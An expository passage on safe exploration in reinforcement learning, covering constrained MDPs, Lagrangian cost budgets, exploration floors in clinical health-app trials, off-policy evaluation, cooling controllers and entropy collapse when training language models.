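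The learner also has to know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner can measure the distance between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. In their example, a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a program that compares only their sizes will treat a dangerous case as familiar. On the old dock, a rotten board can look just like a sound one to the camera, and the robot would drive onto it without asking.

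Smaller accidents do give warning of some dangers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who recovers from food poisoning and is more careful afterwards, and suggest that learners without a mentor might learn from such bad but survivable experiences. Their model doesn't yet include this. A board that creaks or bends under the robot could be a similar warning, if the robot has some reason to connect the creak with a fall it has never experienced.

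## Replacing a prohibition with a budget for violations

A creaking board does no lasting damage, and a manager might accept a few such accidents if they help the robot learn. Researchers usually write such a cost budget as a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which adds a cost to each step of an MDP and sets a limit d:

> maximise the expected total reward, subject to an expected total cost of at most d

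The totals usually cover one episode, such as one trip across the dock. Suppose the engineer has deleted the move off the ledge, but the manager still wants the robot to stay off the strip because people walk there. Each entry has a cost of 1, and the limit is d = 0.01 per trip. A policy that enters the strip 10,000 times in a million trips complies with this limit, although its first entry would break a prohibition.

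These entries can be deliberate. The strip is worth 9 and the aisle 8.1, so the best policy within the limit takes the strip on one trip in a hundred, chosen at random, and earns 8.109 on average. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) notes that the best policy in a CMDP may need random choices, which the best policy in an ordinary MDP never does. Here it needs them to use up the whole budget, because the strip earns more than the aisle.

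Some of the theory discounts the cost as well as the reward. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 100 then counts for about 0.00003, so late violations use hardly any of the budget.

### Learning the price of a violation

The *Lagrangian method* puts a price λ on each unit of cost. The learner maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each episode it adjusts the price:

> λ ← λ + η (cost − d), or 0 if that is negative

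The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for violations, rises while the learner exceeds the limit and falls while the learner stays below it. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. Ray and colleagues prefer this to a fixed penalty because a designer can't check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A Lagrangian method instead searches for the multiplier during training, using the limit the designer chose.

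Suppose the robot already knows what both routes are worth, the price starts at 0, and η = 0.01. The strip is worth 9 − λ, so the robot takes it on the first trip. The cost exceeds the limit by 0.99, and the price rises by 0.0099. The robot keeps taking the strip until the price passes 0.9, which takes 91 trips. It then switches to the aisle, and the price falls by 0.0001 per trip. Each time the price drops below 0.9, the robot enters the strip once and the price jumps back up. In the long run, the robot enters the strip once every hundred trips, which is the rate the limit allows.

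The robot exceeds the limit early because of the update rule. As long as the penalty per entry stays above zero, it equals η times the total number of entries over the limit so far. For the penalty to stay at about 0.9 with η = 0.01, the robot must have exceeded the limit by about 90 entries, and it never offsets them by staying under the limit later.

An engineer could avoid this by starting the penalty at 5, but the robot would then make about 41,000 trips before it first tried the strip. A larger η also reduces the budget overrun, but it makes the penalty swing more when cost measurements are noisy. *PID Lagrangian* methods try to damp these swings by also reacting to how quickly the cost is changing.

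A real learner has to find out which actions count as violations and how heavily to penalize them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods with neither a model nor a store of past experience must repeatedly encounter unsafe events to learn about them.

### Three guarantees

On each trip in the example, the robot's policy is either "take the strip", with a cost of 1, or "take the aisle", with a cost of 0. The average cost meets the limit, but about one policy in a hundred has a cost 100 times the limit. Whether the robot satisfies the constraint therefore depends on whether the constraint applies to the final policy, the average over training, or every policy used in training.

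Vaswani and colleagues give a guarantee for the final policy. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often in a simulator and builds a model from the samples. It then alternates between finding the best policy under the current penalty for violations and updating that penalty. It outputs a mixture, which picks one of these policies at random and follows it. With high probability, the mixture satisfies the constraint and earns close to the best possible reward. The algorithm tries each forbidden action many times even when its final policy has zero violation, but this does no harm in a simulator.

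A learner without a simulator has to run its policies in the world, so researchers also add up the violations during training. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, sum each episode's expected cost minus the limit, counting a negative total as zero. If the limit is 10 and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 20, the total never exceeds 10 and returns to zero after every second episode. A stricter measure, *hard* violation, counts only the excesses, so it grows by 10 every two episodes. Liu and colleagues bound the first measure and prove that their algorithm can return a final policy with no violation. During training, however, the algorithm is designed to underestimate uncertain costs, so it doesn't guarantee that every policy it runs stays within the limit.

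*Optimistic–pessimistic* methods aim for every policy to comply with the limit on expected cost. They start from a policy known to be safe. When rewards and costs are uncertain, they assume both are as high as the data allow. The high reward estimates encourage exploration, while the high cost estimates restrict it, because a new policy is run only if its expected cost under those estimates is within the limit. The policy priors described earlier work in a similar way.

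In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the worst case, which is usually too hard to compute, with randomly drawn models of the environment. A new policy must meet a tightened limit in all of them. It must also be expected to collect enough information, so the learner explores only when the policy that looks best would yield too little. They prove that every policy complies with high probability, though the proof can require many models. Far fewer were enough in their experiments, which include a real robot.

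A *log-barrier* method adds a multiple of the logarithm of the safety margin to the reward. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and pushes the policy back from the safety limit, provided that each update is small enough not to jump across it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the safety guarantee to policies that the learner runs only to gather data. In the paper's experiments, the barrier method never crossed the limit, while a Lagrangian method crossed it repeatedly but came closer to the best reward.

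The limit applies to the expected cost, so the robot may enter the strip even when every policy complies. The policy that takes the strip on one trip in a hundred complies even on the trips when it enters. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider this inadequate when a single violation can cause damage, as with a rover on Mars. They require that, with high probability, every state the rover visits during the whole run is safe. Like SafeOpt, their method relies on a known safe starting area and a known limit on how quickly safety changes from place to place.

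### Violations during training

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well learners respect constraints while training. The announcement gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

Ray and colleagues tested several methods on 18 of these tasks. A simple point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged walker had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changed in every episode. Each episode had 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 unsafe steps. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

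The table compares the results with those of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, run without regard to the costs. TRPO is a related method, and CPO is a version of TRPO that tries to enforce the limit at every update.

| Method | Reward | Final policy's excess over the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
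| TRPO with a Lagrangian price | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

The Lagrangian methods' final policies almost met the limit, but over all of training the methods accumulated about a quarter as much cost as a learner that ignored safety. CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all the tasks, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. The exact rankings are uncertain because the experiments used three runs per task and hand-tuned settings.

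They recommend reporting the average cost over all of training, a measure that *SHAPO* (2026) still uses on two of the original tasks. They acknowledge that this average can be the same whether the cost is steady or swings widely.

Newer methods and benchmarks show much the same pattern. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that CPO often exceeded the limit during training on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster benchmark and tests seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps each. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty ended within the limit on 96 per cent of the combinations of task and level, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary PPO, but it rarely earned the most reward.

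Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four methods exceeded the cost limit during training at the easiest level. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to run without breaking a speed limit. All four methods complied by the end of training, but three had exceeded the cost limit earlier, and the fourth barely learned to run. P3O learned fastest across the eight tasks, but on this one its average excess over training was larger than the cost limit itself. In every task where the plain or PID version of the Lagrangian method exceeded the limit, the PID version had the smaller excess.

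An average over episodes can also hide very bad ones. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested six training runs of PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on a simulated car, for 200 episodes each. The car stayed within the limit in 79 per cent of episodes but reached more than four times the limit in 13 per cent.

### When the budget shrinks to zero

Many guarantees depend on the *slack*, written ζ, which is the largest margin by which any policy's cost falls below the limit d. On the dock, the aisle has a cost of 0, so the slack equals d, which is 0.01. Since costs can't be negative, the slack is never larger than d, and a manager who set d = 0 to try to turn the budget back into a prohibition would leave no slack.

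Suppose the final policy must have no violation and earn a reward within g of the best possible. Vaswani and colleagues prove that the number of simulator samples needed, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

> S A / ((1 − γ)⁵ g² ζ²)

for S states and A actions. Reducing d from 0.01 to 0.001 on the dock multiplies this by 100. At d = 0 the formula divides by zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the growth on the hardest problems with small positive slack.

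The slack ζ matters because the learner can only estimate the cost. To be sure of complying, it has to aim for a slightly stricter limit, which loses reward of up to roughly the Lagrange multiplier times the tightening. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which finds the same dependence on 1/ζ², allows for a multiplier of up to 8/ζ and tightens the limit by gζ/32, so the loss is up to roughly g/4, which is tolerable. But the learner then needs to know the costs to within roughly gζ. Halving an error takes four times as many samples, so the number of samples grows as 1/(gζ)².

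If the final policy may exceed the limit by g, the bound no longer depends on the slack, and Vaswani and colleagues show that the problem is no harder than one without a constraint. When the limit d is 0, however, this allows an expected cost of up to g, so the prohibition becomes a budget again.

Methods that keep every policy within the limit d also need slack. For one optimistic–pessimistic method, Liu and colleagues cite a regret bound that grows as 1/(d − c), where c is the cost of the known safe policy. Vignola's method and the log-barrier method both require a starting policy whose cost is strictly below d, which is impossible when d = 0.

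A program can still run with d = 0, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) runs ten existing methods this way on Safety-Gymnasium. In the Lagrangian example, the multiplier could then only rise. As long as the robot didn't explore, it would enter the strip about 90 times and then stop for good, so only its final policy would obey the ban.

Exploration sharpens the difference between a small budget and none. An ε-greedy robot that prefers the aisle enters the strip on a fraction ε/2 of its trips, so with d = 0.01 it complies if ε is at most 0.02. The schedule ε = 0.5/n falls to this level at the 25th trip, and every policy from then on complies even though the robot tries the strip infinitely often. A positive budget per trip is therefore compatible with the infinite-visit condition. With d = 0, any exploration rate above zero on the strip breaks the constraint, so the robot must give the strip probability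 zero, which an action mask does.

### The case for a budget

Some risks can't be eliminated. Tomilin and colleagues contrast self-driving cars, which can't be perfectly safe among unpredictable pedestrians, with nuclear reactor control, which leaves no margin for error. On a dock where the wheels can slip anywhere, no policy can meet a limit of d = 0, but a positive limit can still separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

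A budget also lets the manager measure how much reward a rule gives up. In 100,000 trips, a robot that uses its allowance of 0.01 enters the strip about 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate what the strip is worth. Under a prohibition, it would never enter the strip and could not make that estimate. The Lagrange multiplier of 0.9 is the reward that the robot would gain from one more permitted entry, so the manager can use it to judge whether a separate walkway for people is worth building. Tomilin and colleagues made a similar comparison by training PPO with a Lagrange multiplier under limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

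Ray and colleagues add that a separate limit can carry over from one job to another, and give the example of a rule against striking a human. But few people would want to express this rule as a budget, since a limit of 0.01 strikes per trip would let the robot hit someone once every hundred trips.

Averaging also makes little sense when the harm is irreversible, because after a fall without the technician there can be no more safe trips to lower the average.

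An engineer can prohibit some harms and set a budget for others. On the dock, the engineer can delete the move off the ledge and set a budget for entering the strip, if the manager accepts occasional entries. The penalty for entering the strip then affects only how often the robot uses it, and neither exploration nor exceeding the budget can take the robot over the edge.

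## Exploration floors and excluded actions in deployed systems

Some of the best-documented deployed reinforcement learning systems are phone apps that health researchers test in clinical trials. Several times a day, the app decides whether to send the participant a message, and it learns from what the participant does next. The researchers forbid messages in some situations and let the app explore in the rest, without letting its exploration decay to zero.

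### HeartSteps

HeartSteps encourages people to walk more. Its first version didn't learn. It chose at random five times a day, sending a suggestion to walk with probability 0.3, a suggestion to sit less with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), the researchers set these probabilities to average three suggestions a day, after starting with two in a pilot. They did not derive them from a theorem about learning.

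The second version, for people with mildly raised blood pressure, does learn. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that keeps a probability distribution for how much a walking suggestion would increase the participant's steps over the next half hour. Using *Thompson sampling*, the program sends the suggestion with a probability equal to the probability that this benefit outweighs the estimated burden of another message. As data accumulate, that probability can approach 0 or 1, and exploration then nearly stops. HeartSteps prevents this by keeping the probability of sending between 0.1 and 0.8. Even when the calculated probability that a suggestion is worthwhile is 97 per cent, the program sends nothing one time in five.

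These limits are *exploration floors*, fixed lower bounds on the probability of each permitted action. The floor is 0.1 for sending a suggestion and 0.2 for sending nothing. On average, over a hundred decisions, the system still sends at least ten suggestions to a participant who never responds, and it sends nothing at least twenty times to one who always responds.

The scientific team chose both numbers. Liao and colleagues wanted the program to keep exploring because people change. In the first version, suggestions had less effect on walking the longer a participant had been in the study. They also wanted data that researchers could use afterwards to estimate how other rules for sending suggestions would have performed.

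The floors apply only when the participant is available. The program sends nothing if the sensors indicate that the participant might be driving. This probably happens often, because two of the five daily decisions fall around the morning and evening commutes. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* mentions that the first version also sent nothing to a person who was already walking. *Did we personalize?* (2023), which uses a HeartSteps trial with 91 users as a case study, treats people as unavailable when sending nothing is the only ethical or feasible action.

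The exploration floor and the prohibition don't conflict, because they apply in different situations. While the participant is driving, only one action is permitted, so a floor on the permitted actions has no effect. The trial can't measure how a suggestion affects a driver, but that information isn't needed.

But the ban works only when the sensors detect a drive. If they missed one drive in a hundred, the floor of 0.1 would make the program send a suggestion at at least one in a thousand of its decisions during drives.

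### Oralytics

Oralytics is an app that prompts people to brush their teeth and measures their brushing with a connected toothbrush. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report on a trial that enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The app made two decisions a day for each person over 70 days. Those 140 decisions were too few to learn much about one person, so the program pooled everyone's data and updated its estimates once a week.

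The probability of sending a prompt stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, so each participant could expect at least 28 prompts and at least 28 decisions without one. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the probability follows a smooth curve between these limits. It is roughly a third when a prompt has no estimated benefit and rises with the estimate. Because the curve is smooth, a small change in the data causes only a small change in the probabilities, so a repeat of the trial would treat people similarly.

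The team chose the steepness of the curve by simulation but set the limits beforehand, using earlier data and expert knowledge. The simulations in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) had used wider limits, 0.1 and 0.9. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) justify the limits by statistical power, the chance that the trial detects a real effect.

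The main danger to participants was too many prompts or too few. The program's reward includes a penalty for prompting someone who has recently had many prompts, but does not forbid it. Staff also checked the number of prompts on a dashboard every day and called the engineers if it was outside set thresholds. Trella and colleagues add that when an action can have side effects, such as giving a drug, the participant's current state restricts the available actions.

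The Oralytics researchers also planned for software failures. If the program couldn't build its schedule of prompts, it chose each action with probability 0.5. People still got some prompts, and the researchers could use the data because they knew the probability of each one. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oralytics and a second app trial, MiWaves, both checked whether the probabilities stayed within their limits, and that neither found a breach.

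To test whether the program had learned anything, the team analysed the 72 participants whose data had been saved correctly. For each of 16 situations, they ran 500 simulations of the trial in which prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the program's estimates with those from the real trial. The program had learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing badly, has had few prompts and hasn't opened the app. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning when someone has been brushing well and using the app. In a third situation, the estimate rose steadily during the trial, but similar rises appeared by chance in the simulations. These results don't show how much the prompts improved brushing overall, which is a question for the trial's main analysis.

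### A trial with a random comparison group

Google's PEARL trial used ε-greedy exploration to choose among twelve kinds of message, combining six themes with two delivery times. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and assigned each to one of four groups. One group got messages chosen by the learner, another got random messages, a third got messages based on an initial survey, and the last got none.

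The exploration rate is unclear because the paper defines ε as the probability of a random choice and sets it at 0.7 or 0.8, but also states that a lower ε means more exploration. If the definition is right, 70 to 80 per cent of the messages were random, and each kind of message had a probability of at least about 6 per cent. If the other statement is right, 20 to 30 per cent were random, and the minimum probability was about 2 per cent. The team used the more exploratory setting when its models differed on the best message.

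Comparison with the random group measures what the learner gained over pure exploration. After one month, people in the learner's group walked 218 more steps a day than those in the random group. After two months, this difference was no longer statistically significant, although the learner's group still walked 210 more steps than people who got no messages.

### Estimating how another policy would have done

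An action's *propensity* is the probability with which the program chose it, recorded at the time of the choice. Suppose researchers want to use a log to estimate how people would have brushed if the app had always sent a prompt. They can't just average the results of the prompts it sent, because the app chose when to send them.

For example, suppose prompted participants brush well on 5 per cent of mornings and 15 per cent of evenings, and the app sends a prompt with probability 0.2 in the morning and 0.8 in the evening. Four out of five prompts then go out in the evening, so the success rate after a prompt is 13 per cent. If the app always sent a prompt, the rate would be 10 per cent.

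*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects the average by dividing each result by its propensity, so a success after a morning prompt counts five times and one after an evening prompt counts 1.25 times. In 1,000 mornings, the app sends about 200 prompts and records about 10 successes. These count as 50, the number expected if the app had sent a prompt on all 1,000 mornings.

More generally, suppose the log contains n decisions. On the ith one, the program saw situation xᵢ, took action aᵢ with propensity pᵢ and received reward rᵢ. If a new policy would take that action with probability π(aᵢ | xᵢ), its estimated average reward is

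> (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ] rᵢ

To see why this works, let p(a | x) be the propensity of action a in situation x, and R(x, a) its average reward. The expected value of one term in that situation is

> Σ p(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × R(x, a) = Σ π(a | x) R(x, a)

where both sums run over the actions. The propensities cancel, which leaves the average reward of the new policy. But they cancel only if every action that the new policy might take had a positive propensity. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) calls this condition *full support*.

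A positive propensity may still be too small to be useful. Suppose the new policy always takes one action, which had a constant propensity p and succeeds with probability q. Each term in the estimate is 1/p with probability pq and 0 otherwise. Its mean is q and its mean square is q/p, so if the decisions are independent,

> standard error = √[(q/p − q²)/n]

The table gives the standard error for a success rate of 0.1.

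| Propensity | 100,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0014 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.0022 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.032 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined |

With 100,000 decisions and a propensity of 0.01, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. Getting the standard error back down to 0.003 would take a million decisions.

Oralytics recorded about 10,000 usable decisions. In a log of that size, a propensity of 0.01 would give a standard error nearly a third as large as the success rate. Raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the error from 0.010 to 0.007, but increases the minimum number of prompts per participant from 14 to 28. The real errors are probably larger than those in the table, because decisions about the same participant aren't independent.

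The errors grow much faster when researchers evaluate a whole sequence of decisions, because they have to multiply the weights. If each prompt has a propensity of 0.2, five prompts in a row have a probability of 0.00032, so the result gets a weight of 3,125. The main Oralytics analysis estimates only how sending a prompt affects the brushing that follows.

Recording the wrong propensities also distorts the estimate. If a program records 0.2 when it sent prompts with probability 0.1, the estimated success rate is half the true value. Trella and colleagues saved the probabilities during the trial because software changes can make them hard to reconstruct later.

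### When the log lacks an action

An action with a propensity of zero never appears in the log, so it adds nothing to the sum in the weighting formula. This is equivalent to giving it a reward of zero.

This can make a dangerous policy look good. Suppose the dock robot obeys the ban and always goes ahead from the strip, for a reward of 10. An engineer uses its log to evaluate a new policy that goes left on one visit in ten. The true average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, but the formula gives 9 because the log contains no falls.

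*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) measures the problem by the *support divergence*, the average probability that the new policy gives to actions missing from the log. It is 0.1 in the example. If the engineer knows that no reward is below −50 or above 10, the error is at most 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is the actual error here. The engineer can calculate the divergence without knowing what the missing actions would do, and reject any policy whose divergence is too high.

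A ban on certain actions causes no difficulty in evaluating a new policy that also excludes them, because full support is needed only for the actions the new policy might take. A probability floor on every permitted action is therefore enough to evaluate any policy that takes only permitted actions.

Sometimes an action is missing for a less serious reason, and researchers do want to know its value. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers a system whose choices change from one batch of data to the next. If the first batch offers actions 1, 2 and 3 and the second offers 1, 2 and 4, neither batch alone is enough to evaluate a policy that uses all four. The two together can be enough, provided the rewards haven't changed between batches.

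Many systems follow a fixed rule and don't randomise. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes an estimator for logs from such systems. It relies on the fact that a fixed rule can still take different actions in nearly identical situations. If an app prompts everyone who brushed for less than 60 seconds, people who brushed for 59 and 61 seconds are probably alike, so comparing them shows the effect of the prompt. The comparison doesn't show the effect on people who brush for two minutes, because the app never prompts anyone like them.

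Otherwise, the researchers need a model that predicts the missing rewards from other actions or situations. A model trained only on the robot's safe moves has no falls to learn from, so it would need outside information about the ledge.

### Recommenders

A probability floor under every action works for an app with two choices, but not for a service with millions of videos. With a million videos and a floor of one in ten million for each, the floors would account for a tenth of all recommendations. Over 100,000 decisions, each video would have only a 1 per cent chance of appearing through its floor.

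Recommenders therefore have to choose what to explore, and their operators have to show that exploring is worthwhile. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran experiments on a short-video service with billions of users. They note that ordinary A/B tests, which compare users who get exploratory recommendations with users who don't, often find no effect or a negative effect on engagement. These tests miss part of the benefit, because once exploration has found good new videos, the service can show them to both groups. Su and colleagues instead measured how exploration increased the range of content and how that increase affected users over time.

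*PIE* (2023) separates the cost from the benefit with four groups of users on a large video recommender:

| Group | Sees exploratory videos | Recommendations use data from exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes |

Comparing groups 2 and 1 measures the loss from replacing the usual recommendations with less certain ones. Comparing groups 3 and 1 measures the value of the resulting data to users who aren't shown the exploratory recommendations. Comparing groups 4 and 1 measures the net effect, and *PIE* reports that exploration led to significantly more strong connections between users and video creators.

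### Cooling buildings and data centres

A cooling controller sets fan speeds, valves and water temperatures, and a bad setting can damage equipment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a data-centre controller by Lazic and colleagues explored. It varied each control in a random walk within a safe range and limited the size of every step because large swings could harm the hardware. The engineers took the range from past data if they had any. Otherwise, they began with a narrow range and widened it, much as SafeOpt expands its set of certified settings.

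The limit on step size slows exploration. Suppose a fan may run at between 40 and 80 per cent of full speed and starts at 60, and each random step is at most 2 points up or down. The fan could reach either end of the range in ten steps, but on average it takes about 300 to reach one of them.

The controller used the resulting data to fit a simple model of the plant, then planned with that model. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits the controller with a 17.9 per cent cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres. It also mentions energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a production system trained by *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records and so doesn't need to experiment on the plant during training. These figures measure the effect of each whole system, not how much exploration contributed.

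*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learner that removes most actions before it chooses one. Even with four values for each continuous control, there are about 10 million combinations, which rules about the equipment reduce to about 100,000. The learner then predicts the effect of each remaining combination and removes those likely to break a limit, such as a temperature limit. If none are left, it returns control to the plant's ordinary controller. The equipment rules act as an action mask, but the second filter depends on predictions, so it can let a violation through.

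When the program explores, it favours actions whose predicted returns are uncertain, rather than choosing uniformly among the remaining actions. It measures uncertainty by how much its several models disagree. Suppose one action has a predicted return of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has 9 with an uncertainty of 4. If the program normally subtracts the uncertainty, it prefers the first action, by 9 to 5. When exploring, it adds the uncertainty and prefers the second, by 13 to 11. This directs experiments towards actions that might be better, but doesn't by itself give every permitted action a minimum probability, so the log may not support the kind of evaluation that the health trials allow.

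### How operators decide how much to explore

We found no operator that uses the infinite-visit condition as a criterion. The health researchers set floors to suit the analyses they want to do afterwards, rely on daily checks to catch problems, and review the settings between trials. The HeartSteps team uses data from each version to build a simulator for choosing the next version's algorithm (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*). We found no published exploration rate for a recommender, an advertising system or a cooling controller, though some may exist.

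If a trial ran forever and kept returning to the same situations, a fixed floor and the schedule ε = 0.5/n would both satisfy the infinite-visit condition for the permitted actions. In a finite trial, however, the schedule can leave an action almost untried, and the few results for that action would be hard to use. By the 140th decision in the same situation, the lower-rated of two actions would have a propensity of about 0.002, so a single result would get a weight of about 560 in the estimate, compared with at most five under the Oralytics floor.

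## Exploration in the training of language models

A language model has far more to explore than a recommender. It writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could set a minimum probability for each one.

The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The network gives every token a logit. The program turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula given earlier for policy-gradient methods, then samples a token from them. This is Boltzmann exploration with logits in place of estimated values and no separate ε.

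To train a model on mathematics or code, developers often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer. The model writes several responses to the same problem, typically eight. GRPO, a common algorithm, calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If one response in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and the others' advantages are about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

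### Possible but never sampled

Every logit is finite, so every response has a positive probability. Suppose that one kind of response depends on three unusual tokens, and that the model picks each of them with probability 0.01 when it gets that far. The whole response then has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. If a training run samples 100,000 responses in which it could occur, the chance that it occurs at all is

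> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose a language model gives a particular response about once in a million attempts, and training samples far fewer responses than that. The response will probably never appear in training, so the model can't be rewarded for it if it solves a hard problem, or penalised for it if the developers want to forbid it. But if the finished model then writes 100 million responses of the same sort for customers, it will appear about 100 times.

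### Temperature and truncated sampling

Developers can adjust the spread of the token probabilities with the Boltzmann temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 at T = 1. At T = 2 they become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. At T = 0.6 they become 0.978, 0.021 and 0.0005, so the rarest token is about 20 times less likely than at T = 1. No positive temperature makes a probability exactly zero.

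Truncated sampling forbids some tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, removes the others, and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, it keeps the first two tokens in the example and removes the third. At T = 0.6, it keeps only the first. A removed token can't appear in that position however many responses the model writes, so the infinite-visit condition fails for that token.

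Truncation works like an action mask, but it removes unlikely tokens rather than dangerous ones. It can remove a rare but necessary step in a proof and keep a harmful token that has a high probability.

### How training narrows the distribution

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. For token probabilities p, it is −Σ p ln p, which researchers average over the positions in a text. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.10. The entropy falls to 0.36 if their probabilities are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and to 0.06 if they are 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001.

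Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When entropy was not controlled, it dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall and 76 per cent of the gain in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. A practitioner's account, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the same decline in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

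Cui and colleagues found that one curve describes the relation between entropy H and the score R:

> R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a = 10 and b = 50, a model with an entropy of 0.36 scores about 35.7 and one with an entropy of 0.06 scores 39.4. The score reaches its maximum of 40 when the entropy is zero, so the second model has almost nothing left to gain. The researchers used only the first 36 steps of training to predict scores over the next 200, with an average error of about one percentage point. They don't claim that the curve is universal, because other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and with off-policy data.

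Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. Suppose two tokens both lead to correct answers, and the model picks one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Training reinforces the more likely token nine times as often, so its probability rises further. More generally, entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages were mostly likely already, and it rises when rare tokens have high advantages. They prove this for a simplified model with a separate logit for every token in every state. In a real model, a few tokens account for most of the effect. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, their measure of the effect averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02 per cent of tokens and 0.003 for all tokens.

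### Attempts to keep the entropy up

The traditional remedy adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.001 and below had little effect, while 0.01 made the entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't raise scores above those of other methods. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered scores.

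Other remedies change how much an update can alter each token's probability. Algorithms such as PPO stop raising a token's probability once it exceeds the old probability by 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012 in one round, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *Clip-higher* raises the limit to 28 per cent, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise slightly further. Two methods from Cui and colleagues target the few tokens with the largest effect on entropy. *Clip-Cov* leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and *KL-Cov* penalises changes to their probabilities.

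The table gives their average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

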